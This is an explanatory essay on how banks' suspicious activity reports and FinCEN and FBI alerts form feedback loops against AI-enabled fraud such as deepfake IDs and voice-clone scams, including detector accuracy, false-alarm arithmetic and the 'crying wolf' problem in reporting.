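# How private reports and government alerts feed each other on AI-enabled crime

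## What a loop of reports and alerts is

Banks, network operators and online companies often see a crime before the police do, and in many countries they report their suspicions to a central body. That body compares the reports, works out how the criminals operate and sends the firms an alert describing the methods. The alert helps the firms know what to look for, which changes what they detect and report next, forming a loop. Governments and industries run such loops against money laundering, fraud and computer intrusion. Some now include reports of AI-enabled crime, in which the offender uses an AI system as a tool, for example to clone a voice for a fraud.

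Suppose a bank reopens a new customer's file because money leaves the account as fast as it arrives. A reverse image search on the customer's driver's licence photo finds the same face in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. The bank reports its suspicion to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives such reports, and other banks send in similar ones. Reports of suspected deepfakes, which are realistic but false media made with AI, began to increase in 2023, according to the alert FinCEN (2024) published on 13 November 2024 to tell US financial institutions what to look for.

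### The terms

The report a bank files in the United States is called a suspicious activity report (SAR). A financial institution must file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves money from illegal activity, as FinCEN (2023) reminded banks in an alert on cryptocurrency scams. A report therefore records a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether it was right.

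A typology describes how criminals carry out a kind of crime, based on many reports. The typology for the forged licence is roughly that offenders use generative AI to make or alter identity documents, open accounts with them, and move the proceeds of other frauds through those accounts. A red flag is an observable sign that suggests a typology is present. The match with the gallery of AI-generated faces is one of nine red flags in the deepfake alert, and FinCEN cautioned that no single one is proof.

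An alert is a notice to private firms that describes a typology, its red flags and what to report. It usually includes a key term, a code that firms put in their reports so that analysts can find and count them. The code for deepfakes is FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD. Daniels (2024) told a House committee that the codes help FinCEN and law enforcement identify and review reports on one topic. They need this help because US institutions file so many reports, with 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025 according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

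Feedback is what those who file reports learn about how useful their reports were, and it is the least settled part of the arrangement. The Commonwealth's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a handbook for governments, suggests ways to give feedback, none of them mandatory.

### Six steps

The loop has six steps: detect, report, collect, analyse, alert, and then act and report again. The fullest record of all six comes from the theft of paper checks from the US mail, a crime that doesn't require AI.

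1. Detect. An employee or a piece of software notices something wrong. Banks found, for instance, that poorly made counterfeit checks are often on the wrong paper. Thieves preferred cash machines and phone deposits, where no bank employee meets them. Whatever a firm fails to notice never enters the loop.

2. Report. The firm files a SAR. Institutions filed more than 350,000 on check fraud in 2021, 23 percent more than in 2020, as FinCEN noted in its alert on mail theft. In 2022 the figure passed 680,000.

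3. Collect. One body gathers the reports of many firms in one place. A bank sees only its own customers, so a pattern that spreads thinly over hundreds of banks may be visible only here.

4. Analyse. Analysts look for what the reports have in common and check it against police information and open sources. The result is a typology.

5. Alert. On 27 February 2023 FinCEN published the typology with its red flags and asked banks to write FIN-2023-MAILTHEFT in any report that fitted.

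6. Act and report again. Banks can now train staff, hold a suspicious deposit or look again at an old account, and their next reports carry the code. In the six months after the alert 841 institutions filed 15,417 such reports, covering about $688 million in actual and attempted transactions, according to FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*.

That last document is a trend analysis, a study FinCEN published of the reports it received on one subject. It gave banks more detail about the crime. Thieves altered the stolen check in about 44 percent of cases, used it as a template for counterfeits in 26 percent, and signed it fraudulently in 20 percent.

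### When a loop is closed

A loop is closed when the alert measurably changes what firms detect or report. If banks read the alert but none of them use it, the loop stays open, even if the typology is good.

By this measure the mail-theft loop closed, at least on the reporting side. The code did not exist before the alert, so each of the 15,417 reports that used it was in some way a response to the alert. The count doesn't show whether banks also caught more thieves, because many of these cases might have reached FinCEN anyway as ordinary check fraud. The monthly number stayed between 2,307 and 2,918, without the steady climb one might expect if banks were gradually learning to spot the crime. Comparing detection before and after the alert would give better evidence, but the trend analysis covers only reports that came after it.

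FinCEN has been through the loop of reports and alerts twice on cryptocurrency investment scams, often called "pig butchering", in which a stranger befriends the victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. It published an alert in September 2023. Three years later it announced that it had analysed 33,904 related reports, filed up to the end of 2025 and tied to about $12.7 billion. The same day, it published a new alert with red flags for the overseas compounds that run the scams. The number of reports grew by nearly 11 percent a month, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*. That growth could come from more scams, more attentive bank staff or wider use of the right label.

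No such figures exist for deepfakes. FinCEN's list of trend analyses had no entry on them as of June 2026, so nobody outside the agency can yet tell how much that alert changed what banks do.

### Four things that resemble a loop

A consumer warning goes to possible victims and asks them, at most, to file a complaint with the police. FinCEN keeps these warnings apart from its alerts to financial institutions. Its release on relationship scams, *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), refers institutions to separate alerts for key terms and filing instructions.

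A database of past incidents is closer to a loop, since every loop includes one at the third step. But a database alone only stores cases for people to look up. Nobody has to draw a typology from them or send it to the firms that could use it.

An automatic blocklist matches indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as a malicious address or file. It can stop an attack in seconds without anyone understanding the crime, but it fails once the attacker moves to a new address. A typology describes the attacker's method, so it can still apply after the move.

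A police investigation pursues particular people, which is a different task from finding patterns across cases. *Recommendation 29*, published by CFATF, the Caribbean regional task force on money laundering, reproduces the international standard for the bodies that collect financial reports, and that standard includes both tasks. Operational analysis identifies specific targets and follows their money, while strategic analysis finds trends and patterns. Only strategic analysis produces typologies, though the same report can serve both. In fiscal year 2025, for example, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which tries to recover stolen money, and its partners froze half of it. That helped those victims, but other banks had nothing to look for until somebody compared the cases.

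### Who runs the loops

Financial intelligence units (FIUs) are the national bodies that receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN is the American one, and 182 FIUs belong to the Egmont Group, their worldwide network. Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes four models: units within the judiciary, units that work alongside the police, independent administrative offices that act as a buffer between banks and police, and hybrids. Financial institutions must report. Under the international rule in CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 20*, the law should oblige them to do so promptly once they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime. Others may report voluntarily, as check-cashing shops do in the United States. Reports go only to authorities, while alerts go back to the financial industry. Recommendation 29 provides for information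 to pass to the authorities but does not itself mention information passing back to the banks. A 2020 US law partly fills that gap by requiring FinCEN to publish threat patterns and trends periodically.

Cybersecurity agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, collect reports of break-ins and attacks on computer networks. Reporting to CISA is voluntary for most firms. A 2015 law protects firms from liability when they share threat information but does not require them to report incidents, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and hospitals, to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule that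 puts the 2022 law into effect, already delayed, missed its September date and was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its voluntary form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. These details could do for break-in reports roughly what key terms do for SARs. CISA sends its warnings to network operators and publishes many of them.

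Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are bodies through which firms in the same sector exchange threat information. Reporting is voluntary, and warnings go first to the other members, who are often competitors. This makes the centres quick to set up but dependent on trust. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's centre, argued in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. State and local governments also have a centre, and in September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot that brings that centre together with OpenAI to test AI for cyber defence.

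### Where AI comes in

AI can be the criminal's tool, as with the forged licence. It can also be a service that somebody misuses. The forger may have made the picture through an account with an AI provider, a company that runs an AI model for others to use, and the provider may still have the request. AI can also be the target, as when an attacker steals a model or corrupts its training data.

The company that provides an AI tool and the company whose service a criminal targets often see different parts of the same event. A bank that receives a forged licence usually cannot tell which model produced it, and the AI provider that received the request cannot tell whether any bank accepted the result. A loop that combined their information would give a fuller picture than either has alone. It would still not cover offenders who run openly available models on private computers, where no provider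 can see the requests. Providers also see AI misuse, meaning any harmful use of an AI system by a person, whether or not it is a crime or does damage. For example, someone a provider cuts off for trying to forge a licence may never have defrauded anyone, so no bank would have had anything to report.

Attacks on AI systems are closer to ordinary network security and have their own channels. CISA (2025) issued a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The White House has also called for an ISAC for AI security, but in February 2026 a CISA official could not give a date for it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a US group, announced in July 2026, that brings AI developers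 and essential services together to share software flaws that AI has found. The group aims to fix these flaws before criminals use them, so it does not depend on reports of crime.

### Four tests

Four tests apply to any loop, whatever the crime: speed, coverage, accuracy and whether the recipients can act.

A loop's speed is the time between a crime and a warning reaching someone who can stop the next one. Reports of deepfakes were rising in 2023, and the alert came in November 2024. The second half of a loop can be even slower. FinCEN published its mail-theft analysis in September 2024, a year after the last report it covered.

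Coverage is the share of the crime that reaches the loop. About 1,300 institutions filed the reports behind the 2026 study of cryptocurrency scams, and each typically saw only one phase of a scam. A bank might see the wire transfer and an exchange the purchase of digital coins, while the messages that won the victim's trust passed through a dating site that files no SARs. Collecting reports centrally can connect only the phases that somebody reported.

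Both the reports and what analysts make of them need to be accurate. Egmont Group's *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), a review of how well FIUs perform, found that poor or "defensive" reports, which firms file more to protect themselves than to inform, reduce a unit's ability to produce useful intelligence. FinCEN warned that its $688 million total for mail theft may include duplicates, typing errors and failed attempts. An agency that waits for more reports can describe the crime more reliably, but it warns everyone later.

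The remaining test is whether recipients can spot a red flag and respond to it. Bank staff can hear a customer mention an investment tip from a new online friend, and they can ask questions before the money leaves. A warning that forged faces now look real is much less useful to them unless the bank also has detection software or can demand a live video check. Sometimes the useful response is to ask another bank about a shared customer. US law allows this under a safe harbour, which protects firms from liability when they share information in a set way. Just over 7,200 US institutions had registered to share information this way by fiscal year 2025.

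## Who can see that AI was used, and how false reports arise

An alert about AI-enabled crime depends on somebody noticing the AI, and often nobody is well placed to do so. The AI provider has a record of what a customer did with its tool, the phone company or online platform knows who contacted whom, the bank has a record of the payment, and the victim knows the loss. In a fraud with a cloned voice, for example, these four have little information in common.

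### One fraud from four sides

Suppose a scammer takes forty seconds of a student's voice from a video she posted online. He uploads it to a voice-cloning service, types a few sentences about a car accident and bail money, and plays the result over the phone to her grandfather. The grandfather sends $9,000 to the account the caller names. FinCEN calls this a family emergency scheme in its deepfake alert.

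The AI provider could truthfully report that a customer cloned a young woman's voice and made it plead for bail money. It has the voice sample, the typed sentences and the customer's account details, but it can't tell whether the customer was a scammer, a film student or a company teaching its staff to recognise scams, or whether anybody heard the recording.

The phone company has both phone numbers and the time and length of the call. If the same number rang eighty pensioners that afternoon, the company could report that too. It does not normally listen to calls, so it cannot tell whether the voice was AI-generated.

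The bank could report that an elderly customer sent $9,000 to someone he had never paid before. The receiving bank might add that the money left again within the hour. Both facts are good reasons to suspect fraud, but neither shows how the caller persuaded him.

The grandfather knows the most about the crime. He can report the caller's number, the account, the story and the loss. He can also say that the voice sounded like his granddaughter's and, once he has reached her, that it wasn't her. But he can only infer that a machine produced the voice. Scammers ran this fraud before voice cloning existed, using a good mimic or a sobbing stranger on a bad line.

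To join the four accounts, an investigator needs a detail that appears in more than one of them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes a case where this worked. In March 2025 the FBI froze a bank account that had received money from a property fraud in Missouri. In April a city government office in Oregon lost more than $6 million to an email fraud. FBI staff searched their earlier cases, found the same receiving account and told the banks, and the city's bank recalled the money. In the voice-clone fraud, the AI provider has no record of the bank account and the bank has no audio, so even an agency with both reports might not realise they concern the same crime.

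### How a bank infers AI use

Bank staff can't see a scammer's tools, so they have to infer AI use from the traces it leaves. According to FinCEN, banks often find AI-made documents when they recheck the papers a customer submitted to open an account. A login from an unexpected place, a run of rejected payments or several accounts that behave alike may prompt that check. Besides the reverse image search that exposed the forged licence, staff may run detection software or examine the image's metadata, the information stored with a file about how and when it was made. A live video check can reveal other signs, such as a customer who blames repeated technical glitches, asks to switch to another channel or uses a webcam plugin that can play a prepared video.

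Some of these traces are stronger evidence of AI than others. A match with an online gallery of AI-generated faces is strong evidence. Metadata that names an image generator is also strong evidence, but taking a screenshot removes it, so its absence proves little. If two identity documents give the same person different birth dates, at least one is false, but a forger could have made it with ordinary editing software. An emptied account suggests fraud but doesn't show how it was done.

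FinCEN's alert refers to reports of the "suspected" use of deepfakes, so a SAR that carries the deepfake key term may contain solid evidence of fraud but only a guess that a deepfake was used.

### How accurate detectors and people are

Detection software could turn some of those guesses into findings if it were reliable enough. Researchers usually score it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 50.

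Detectors tend to do well on the kinds of fakes their developers knew about and much worse on new ones. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated video, tested published detectors on generators new to them. Two detectors that analyse how a video changes over time had scored 94.3 and 92.3 on an earlier benchmark but scored 49.8 and 63.1 on the new videos.

Fakes from everyday life cause a similar drop. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had shared on social media or submitted to a detection service in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts, and none reached 90 percent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*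 (2026). Vendors update their products, so these scores may not describe what a bank can buy today.

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) is the test closest to a bank's problem because it concerns identity checks. Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 deepfake images with recent methods. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60, and the worst scored 50. JPEG compression, which phones and websites routinely apply to photos, could lower the scores significantly.

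People do little better with voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgements of genuine recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems. They recognised 71.2 percent of the fakes, about the same as listeners in a 2021 study. But they recognised only 64.1 percent of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7 percent in the earlier study, and took the rest for fakes. Growing suspicion has therefore led to more false alarms without improving the detection of clones.

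Familiarity may not help much either. In an experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), participants took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that listeners detected a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most such studies play short clips without any context. A frightened grandfather on the phone has other clues, such as an odd request for money, but less time to think.

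### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose customers use AI-made documents to open 1,000 out of 1,000,000 bank accounts. A detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms are right.

With *p* for the share of AI-made documents, *s* for the share the detector catches and *f* for its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

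*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Detector catches every AI-made document | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Bank checks only 10,000 accounts that already look suspicious, including 500 with AI-made documents | 450 | 95 | 83% |

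Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more fakes, which makes little difference. Checking only suspicious accounts helps most, which is a good reason to use detection as a second look, as FinCEN describes, but half of the AI-made documents then never reach the detector.

The example also overstates how well detectors work on new material. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes with 1 percent false alarms must have an AUC of at least 89, far above the scores on new material in *DF26*. If a bank reported every alarm from a weaker detector, an even larger share of its reports to the authorities would be false.

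### What the FBI's count measures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts AI-related crime using complaints from victims rather than reports from banks. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, with losses of $893 million. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), IC3 received just over a million complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses.

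Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71 percent, of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for $30 million. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams like the call to the grandfather.

These figures use a loose definition. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". A victim's report that a fake fund claimed to use AI trading software would fit, even if the fraudsters used no AI.

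The totals are also inconsistent. Each complaint has only one crime type, but the AI-related complaints in the table of crime types add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 fewer than the headline figure. The losses in the matching table add up to about $799 million instead of $893 million. The number of complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one part of the report and 8,712 in another. The notes on the data don't explain these differences.

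SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but the true figure could be higher or lower. Many victims surely never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages that fooled them, so some cases go uncounted. But the definition does not require every counted case to involve AI, so the total may also include cases that didn't. The FBI notes that all investment scams together cost over $8 billion, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap would look the same if most of those scams used no AI.

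The arithmetic of false alarms also applies to victims' beliefs. Suppose one scam call in ten uses a cloned voice, and victims judge voices as accurately as the listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. About 18 percent of the victims who believed they had heard a clone would be right. If half the calls used clones, about two-thirds would be right. A victim's belief is more likely to be correct as cloning spreads, but that spread can't be measured directly from the number of people who believe they heard a clone. That number may also rise because the news has covered voice cloning.

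Complaints are still useful because they contain phone numbers, account numbers, scripts and sometimes recordings, which analysts can compare. A victim's opinion that AI was used is a reason to examine that material. The 2025 count is best read as the number of complaints that mention AI. The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so this first count cannot show a trend.

### The crying-wolf problem

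Victims choose whether to complain to the FBI, but the authorities can fine a bank that fails to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The economist Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) analyzes how such fines affect the value of reports. Its title refers to the fable of the boy whose false alarms led people to ignore him.

Takáts makes five assumptions:

- A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the authority learns little more than whether the bank reported the transaction.
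- The authority fines a bank for failing to report money laundering that it later prosecutes, and never for reporting an innocent customer.
- The bank is never certain whether a transaction is laundering.
- The bank has to pay for monitoring before it can report anything.
- Nobody can reconstruct afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked at the time.

Now take a transaction that looks innocent. Reporting it anyway costs the bank an amount *c*. Staying silent costs nothing unless the transaction was laundering after all, with probability *β*, and the authority discovers this without a report, with probability *I*. The bank then pays a fine *F*. It is cheaper to report even innocent-looking transactions once

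*F* > *c* / (*β* × *I*).

Suppose 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the bank's monitoring classifies 90 percent of transactions correctly. About 0.11 percent of the transactions that look innocent are then laundering. If a report costs $50 and the authority uncovers 5 percent of unreported laundering, the bank does best to report every transaction when the fine exceeds about $890,000.

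If a bank reports everything, its reports give the authority no useful information. In the model, higher fines lead to more prosecutions up to a threshold, because they give banks a reason to monitor. Once fines pass that threshold, banks report everything, and prosecutions fall back to what they would be without any reports. Lower reporting costs make this more likely, since halving the cost of a report, *c*, halves the threshold. Software that flags accounts and drafts the reports could therefore make the problem worse.

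Takáts found some support in US data. The fines FinCEN imposed for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, and FinCEN complained at the time of "defensive filing". The pattern fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

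Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that they did not. Inspected banks went on to file about 18 percent more reports. The increase came mainly from banks that faced some disciplinary action, as Takáts would expect. But the share of reports that Italy's FIU rated high-risk did not change, so the additional reports were of about the same quality.

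After an inspection, banks labelled a larger share of their own reports as high-risk, but the FIU saw no such improvement. The banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they may have wanted to look more diligent. The study is still the best evidence against crying wolf, though supervisors did not choose banks at random and the matching may have missed some differences between banks. It also does not refute the model, in which quality falls only when penalties pass the threshold.

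Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) took a gloomier view in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*. They studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had replaced fixed reporting criteria with banks' own assessment of risk. They concluded that banks had started to report on weaker evidence, so false reports probably increased while banks missed less laundering. Their evidence is less direct than the FIU's ratings, because they estimated laundering from police reports and inferred the missed cases from a model. Both findings can be true, since this one concerns a nationwide change of rules and the other concerns the effect of inspecting particular banks.

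Takáts proposes lower fines, a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks take into account the noise their reports add, and the government could return the money to the industry. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will investigate more harmful laundering more intensively anyway, which raises a bank's risk of being caught for not reporting it.

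US regulators have moved in a similar direction without adopting the fee. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April that would let institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity. It would reserve significant enforcement for serious or systemic failures in running an anti-money-laundering programme, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The threshold for enforcement against banks that fail to set up a proper programme would not change. The proposal may reduce the fear behind defensive reports, but an unnecessary report would still cost the bank almost nothing.

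### Whether "AI-enabled" is a useful category

The main argument for a separate AI category is that AI-enabled crimes can't be counted unless they are labelled. When FinCEN published its deepfake alert, no data existed on what deepfakes cost US banks, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. The key term was meant to change that. The category can also affect what firms do. A bank that identifies callers by their voices needs to know whether cloned voices pass its checks, and an AI provider has no reason to search its records unless somebody suspects a criminal used an AI tool.

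However, most of what matters to the victim and the bank depends on the underlying crime. The grandfather's bank should question a sudden $9,000 transfer to a stranger whether the caller used a voice clone or a human mimic. The AI label is also often a guess, and a wrong guess wastes little of the bank's time, because it can add a code in seconds to a SAR it was going to file anyway. If criminals come to use chatbots for most of their emails, an "AI-enabled" category will cover nearly all online fraud and be of little use to analysts.

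It is better to record the crime first and AI as a detail of it. IC3's form does this by offering the AI label only after the user has chosen a crime type, so a mistaken label doesn't change the count of investment frauds or distress scams. Neither the FBI's label nor FinCEN's code records the reason for the suspicion. Analysts would learn much more if each report also recorded whether the suspicion came from a matching image, a detector's score or the victim's impression of a voice. A bank can explain this in the written part of a SAR, but analysts then have to read each explanation before they can count reports by reason.

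## How banks' reports become government alerts, and what comes back

Other banks benefit from the written part of a SAR only if somebody at FinCEN finds it, compares it with similar reports and publishes what they have in common. FinCEN publishes many figures on the reports it receives and the investigators who search them, but far fewer on the information banks get back.

### What a bank has to file

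A US bank must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. For money services businesses, which include money transmitters and many cryptocurrency exchanges, the threshold is $2,000. If the suspect works at the bank, the bank must report any amount. Banks must also report attempted transactions, including payments they stop. The $9,000 that the grandfather sent in the voice-clone fraud is well above the $5,000 threshold. If he had sent $1,500, his bank could still have reported it, because the legal protection for those who file SARs applies to any amount, as FinCEN (2026) reminded institutions in an alert on student aid fraud.

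The bank normally has 30 days after noticing the facts to file the report, and it may not tell the customer about it. If the crime is still going on, the bank should also call the police.

Three parts of the form matter for an alert. Tick boxes record the kind of crime, with space to type in one that isn't listed. A short field called "Filing Institution Note to FinCEN" holds the alert's key term. The narrative explains what happened and why it looked wrong. A bank reporting the forged driver's licence would tick a box for fraud, write FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD in the note and the narrative, and describe how it matched the face to an online gallery.

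The bank keeps the licence itself. Institutions store the documents behind a report for five years and hand them over if FinCEN, the police or a supervisor asks. This suits wire transfers, which a narrative can summarise, better than forged images, where the evidence is in the image itself. An analyst who suspected that forty banks had received pictures from the same image generator would have to request files from all forty to check.

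The number of SARs rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million, about 13,000 a day, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The same database holds routine reports that imply no suspicion, mainly on cash transactions above $10,000, and institutions filed 21.5 million of those in 2025. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 governs both kinds of report, and about 335,000 institutions and other filers are registered to report under it.

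### Who searches the reports

Investigators at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database directly. They ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's review of that year. Some federal agencies have also connected the data to their own systems, which ran another 61.38 million searches, or 96 percent of the total. Many of these are probably automatic checks of a name against the database, so the total of 63.9 million is a poor measure of how often a person reads a SAR.

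The tax authority's criminal investigators mostly use the reports to add to cases that started some other way. They searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, and 88.6 percent of the cases they opened involved somebody who already appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing. At the FBI, 38.8 percent of active investigations of complex financial crime were linked to a SAR or a cash report.

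All of this helps catch particular people, but FinCEN publishes much less that could inform further private reports. In fiscal year 2025 it issued ten public warnings and two trend analyses, compared with about 540 analytical reports for law enforcement and other customers.

### From reports to warnings

FinCEN issues warnings through its advisory programme. It titles them alerts, advisories or notices, and sends some to institutions without publishing them. It says the aim is to help firms improve their monitoring systems so that they file more valuable reports.

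Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to publish trend analyses. Daniels told Congress that FinCEN had published ten by September 2024. By June 2026, FinCEN's list had grown to fourteen. The subjects include fentanyl, Russian oligarchs, wildlife trafficking, business email compromise and the exploitation of elderly people. Only ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, has more than one analysis. Its three analyses let readers follow it over several years.

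The act does not specify which crimes FinCEN should study, and FinCEN chooses subjects based on the government's priorities as well as the reports. Three of the ten warnings in fiscal year 2025 dealt with drug cartels and the Mexican border, three with Iran or terrorist groups, and four with fraud, scams or extortion, including the deepfake alert. Priorities change with administrations. On 29 January 2025, nine days after a new president took office, FinCEN withdrew two alerts from 2024 on violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank. Banks may go on reporting such payments, but a warning and a key term no longer prompt them to. A change in the government's priorities can therefore change the number of reports on a subject.

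### The deepfake alert in full

FinCEN based its alert of 13 November 2024 on bank reports, which had been increasing since 2023, as well as open sources and information from law enforcement and other agencies. The alert describes two kinds of fraud, and the evidence for them differs.

The first is forged identity, the scheme behind the AI-made driver's licence. The name and birth date on the document may be stolen, invented or a mixture of the two, which investigators call a synthetic identity. If the bank accepts the document, the account can receive the proceeds of check fraud, credit card fraud, loan fraud or false unemployment claims. Some of these accounts are funnel accounts, which gather deposits from many places for a criminal network. FinCEN says these findings come from its analysis of reports from financial institutions.

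The second is impersonation, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, or a fake executive orders an employee to make a payment. Here FinCEN cites press coverage and other agencies' publications, including a news story about an employee who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. It does not cite bank reports, which is unsurprising because banks do not hear the calls.

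All nine red flags concern a customer who may be fake or an account with unusual activity, and most would also appear in frauds that involve no AI.

| Red flag in the deepfake alert | Could it appear without AI? |
|---|---|
| The photo looks altered, or does not fit the customer's stated age | Yes, with ordinary editing or a borrowed photo |
| The customer's identity documents contradict each other | Yes, with any careless forgery |
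| The customer uses a webcam plugin in a live check, or blames glitches and asks to switch channel | Yes, a plugin can play any recording |
| The customer refuses multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a texted code | Yes, and some honest customers refuse too |
| The photo matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces | Hardly |
| Detection software flags the photo or video as a deepfake | Only as a false alarm |
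| Detection software flags the customer's written answers as AI text | Only as a false alarm, but honest customers also use chatbots |
| Location or device data do not fit the identity documents | Yes |
| A new account shows rapid transactions, risky payees or many rejected payments | Yes, in most kinds of account fraud |

None of the nine items on the list describes a genuine customer whom a cloned voice has persuaded to send money. The last might catch the account that receives the grandfather's $9,000, but none would help his own bank. The alert also recommends stronger login checks and live video checks, but these too protect the bank from people posing as customers and do not protect customers from people posing as their relatives.

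FinCEN asked banks to include any key terms for the underlying crime along with the deepfake term. A report on a forged licence used to launder stolen checks could carry both FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD and the mail-theft term, and analysts could count it under either. This is close to recording the crime first and AI as a detail, but it depends on a bank employee remembering to include both terms.

FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025 lists the deepfake alert among its publications but gives no count of the reports that carry the alert's key term, and no trend analysis had supplied one by June 2026. This doesn't prove neglect, because FinCEN may have shared figures privately, and it took 18 months to follow its mail-theft alert with an analysis. The deepfake alert reached that age in May 2026. The key term is still in use, since FinCEN's 2026 reminder about relationship scams, *Dating or Defrauding*,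 refers banks to the deepfake alert for filing instructions.

A count alone would also be hard to interpret, because the deepfake code marks only a suspicion. FinCEN could read a sample of the narratives to find out which of the nine red flags lead to well-founded reports. Banks cannot work this out from their own cases.

### How later alerts treat AI

FinCEN's alert of 24 July 2026 on student aid fraud does mention AI. Criminals use stolen identities to enrol "ghost students" at colleges that admit almost everyone and teach online, then collect the student aid left over after the college takes its fees. A student must stay enrolled for 60 percent of the term to receive all of this money, so someone has to do the coursework. FinCEN warned that offenders may use AI to forge identity documents and chatbots to complete assignments. Its source for the chatbots is an Associated Press article.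 The FBI knew of gangs that paid people to do the work.

Yet the alert's nine red flags describe money and accounts, and none mentions AI. For instance, refunds for several unrelated students arrive in one account, or one device logs in to many accounts that have each received a refund. Banks never see the coursework, so a red flag about chatbots would not help them. The alert shows that FinCEN can describe an AI-enabled crime and help banks catch it without asking them to recognise AI.

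Banks write FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD in these reports and may add other key terms that apply. A bank that recognises the refund pattern has little reason to ask how the offender made the documents, so it will often leave out the deepfake code. Any count of AI-enabled crime based on that code would then miss the case.

Another alert, published on 3 September 2026, covers scam centres, the overseas compounds where criminals run fraud on an industrial scale. In the release announcing it, a Treasury official blamed the crime on "emerging technologies and human vulnerabilities", but the release did not mention AI.

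### One loop followed right round

The scam-centre alert is the second round of an exchange that began on 8 September 2023, when FinCEN (2023) issued an alert describing the cryptocurrency investment scams known as pig butchering. FinCEN asked banks to write FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING in their reports, tick "Fraud-Other" and type "Pig Butchering" in the box beside it. The trend analysis published with the scam-centre alert covers the 33,904 reports filed from 8 September 2023 to the end of 2025.

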